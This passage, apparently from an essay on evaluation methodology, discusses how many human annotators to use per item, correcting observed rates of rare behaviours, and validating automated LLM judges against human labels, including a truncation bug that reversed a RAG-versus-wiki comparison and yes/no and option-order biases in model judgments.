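| Offensive texts | 2,500 verdicts, 2 per item | 1,000 verdicts, 140 per item |

In these datasets, one or two annotators per item work best when the evaluator reduces the verdicts on each item to the most common answer, as with a majority vote. Many annotators per item are better when it matters what share of people say yes, such as 55% or 95%. The paper's conclusion that adding annotators is often better than adding items therefore applies mainly to measures that use this share.

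The second column warrants caution. A thousand verdicts at 120 per item cover only about eight comments, a very small sample of what people write. The confidence intervals for the same measure were narrowest with five to seven annotators per item, not 80 or more. Pandita and colleagues did not test their results by collecting new data.

These simulations treat every verdict as if it came from a different person. In practice, a strict annotator affects the verdicts on every output they judge. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for this and recommends that evaluators seriously consider using more annotators for each input.

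Adding outputs also makes an estimate more precise but not more accurate. In the chatbot example, one verdict per reply gives an observed rate of about 3.9% however many replies the annotator reads. Having a second annotator check only the replies that received a yes would take 387 extra verdicts, compared with 20,000 to judge every reply three times. If the errors were independent, about 81 real violations and 9 false alarms would remain, for an observed rate of 0.9%. The two kinds of error would nearly cancel out, but the evaluator would have missed 19 real violations.

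### Human verdicts as a check on automated judges

Cochran also used the 100 claims to check an automated judge, GPT-5.4, which had judged all 373 claims with citations. Cochran had decided in advance that the judge must match the annotators on at least 70% of claims, with a kappa of at least 0.40.

| | First run | After fixing an error |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the first annotator | 54 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
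| Matches with the second annotator | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| RAG claims the judge called supported | 18.9% | 53.8% |
| Wiki claims the judge called supported | 40.2% | 41.5% |

The low agreement led Cochran to discover a mistake in the program, which had shown the judge only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage. This cut off text for 128 of the 132 RAG claims but none of the 241 wiki claims. Fixing the mistake turned a 21-point lead for the wiki into a 12-point lead for RAG. Repeating the first run changed only 10% to 14% of verdicts, so chance could not explain the reversal.

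Even after the fix, the judge did not pass the test against either annotator. Depending on how the annotators settled their six disagreements, the judge could have matched their consensus on 64 to 70 claims, so it might have reached the 70% threshold.

In all the remaining mismatches, an annotator had accepted a claim and the judge had not. Measured against the first annotator's labels, the judge therefore had a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of only 60% (it accepted 47 of the 78 supported claims). Its sensitivity probably also differed between the systems, at about 69% for RAG claims and 53% for wiki claims if the sample was typical of all the claims. That difference alone could have produced the 12-point lead the judge gave RAG, since the first annotator found no gap between the systems.

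Raw agreement can make an automated judge look better than it is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that their exact-match rates on the MT-Bench benchmark were 34 to 41 points higher than their kappas. A judge's rank could change by up to 14 places between benchmarks. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge on the question and the kind of output they will use it for.

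Language models can also favour one answer regardless of the question. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten models about 20 moral dilemmas. Huang asked both whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed the action, so a consistent model should give opposite answers. Huang also varied the order and labels of the options, and measured each bias on a scale from −1 to 1.

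Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. Evaluators can cancel such biases by reversing the question and the order of the options and averaging the results. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias towards either word but a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, even when the options were labelled A and B. Reversing the question and the options does not remove this kind of bias.

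A model that judges outputs for a specific behaviour may not have the same biases as one that answers moral questions. But if it does lean towards yes, it will have lower specificity and so produce more false positives, the error that most inflates the measured rate of a rare behaviour. A human-judged sample will reveal this bias only if it includes plenty of outputs without the behaviour.
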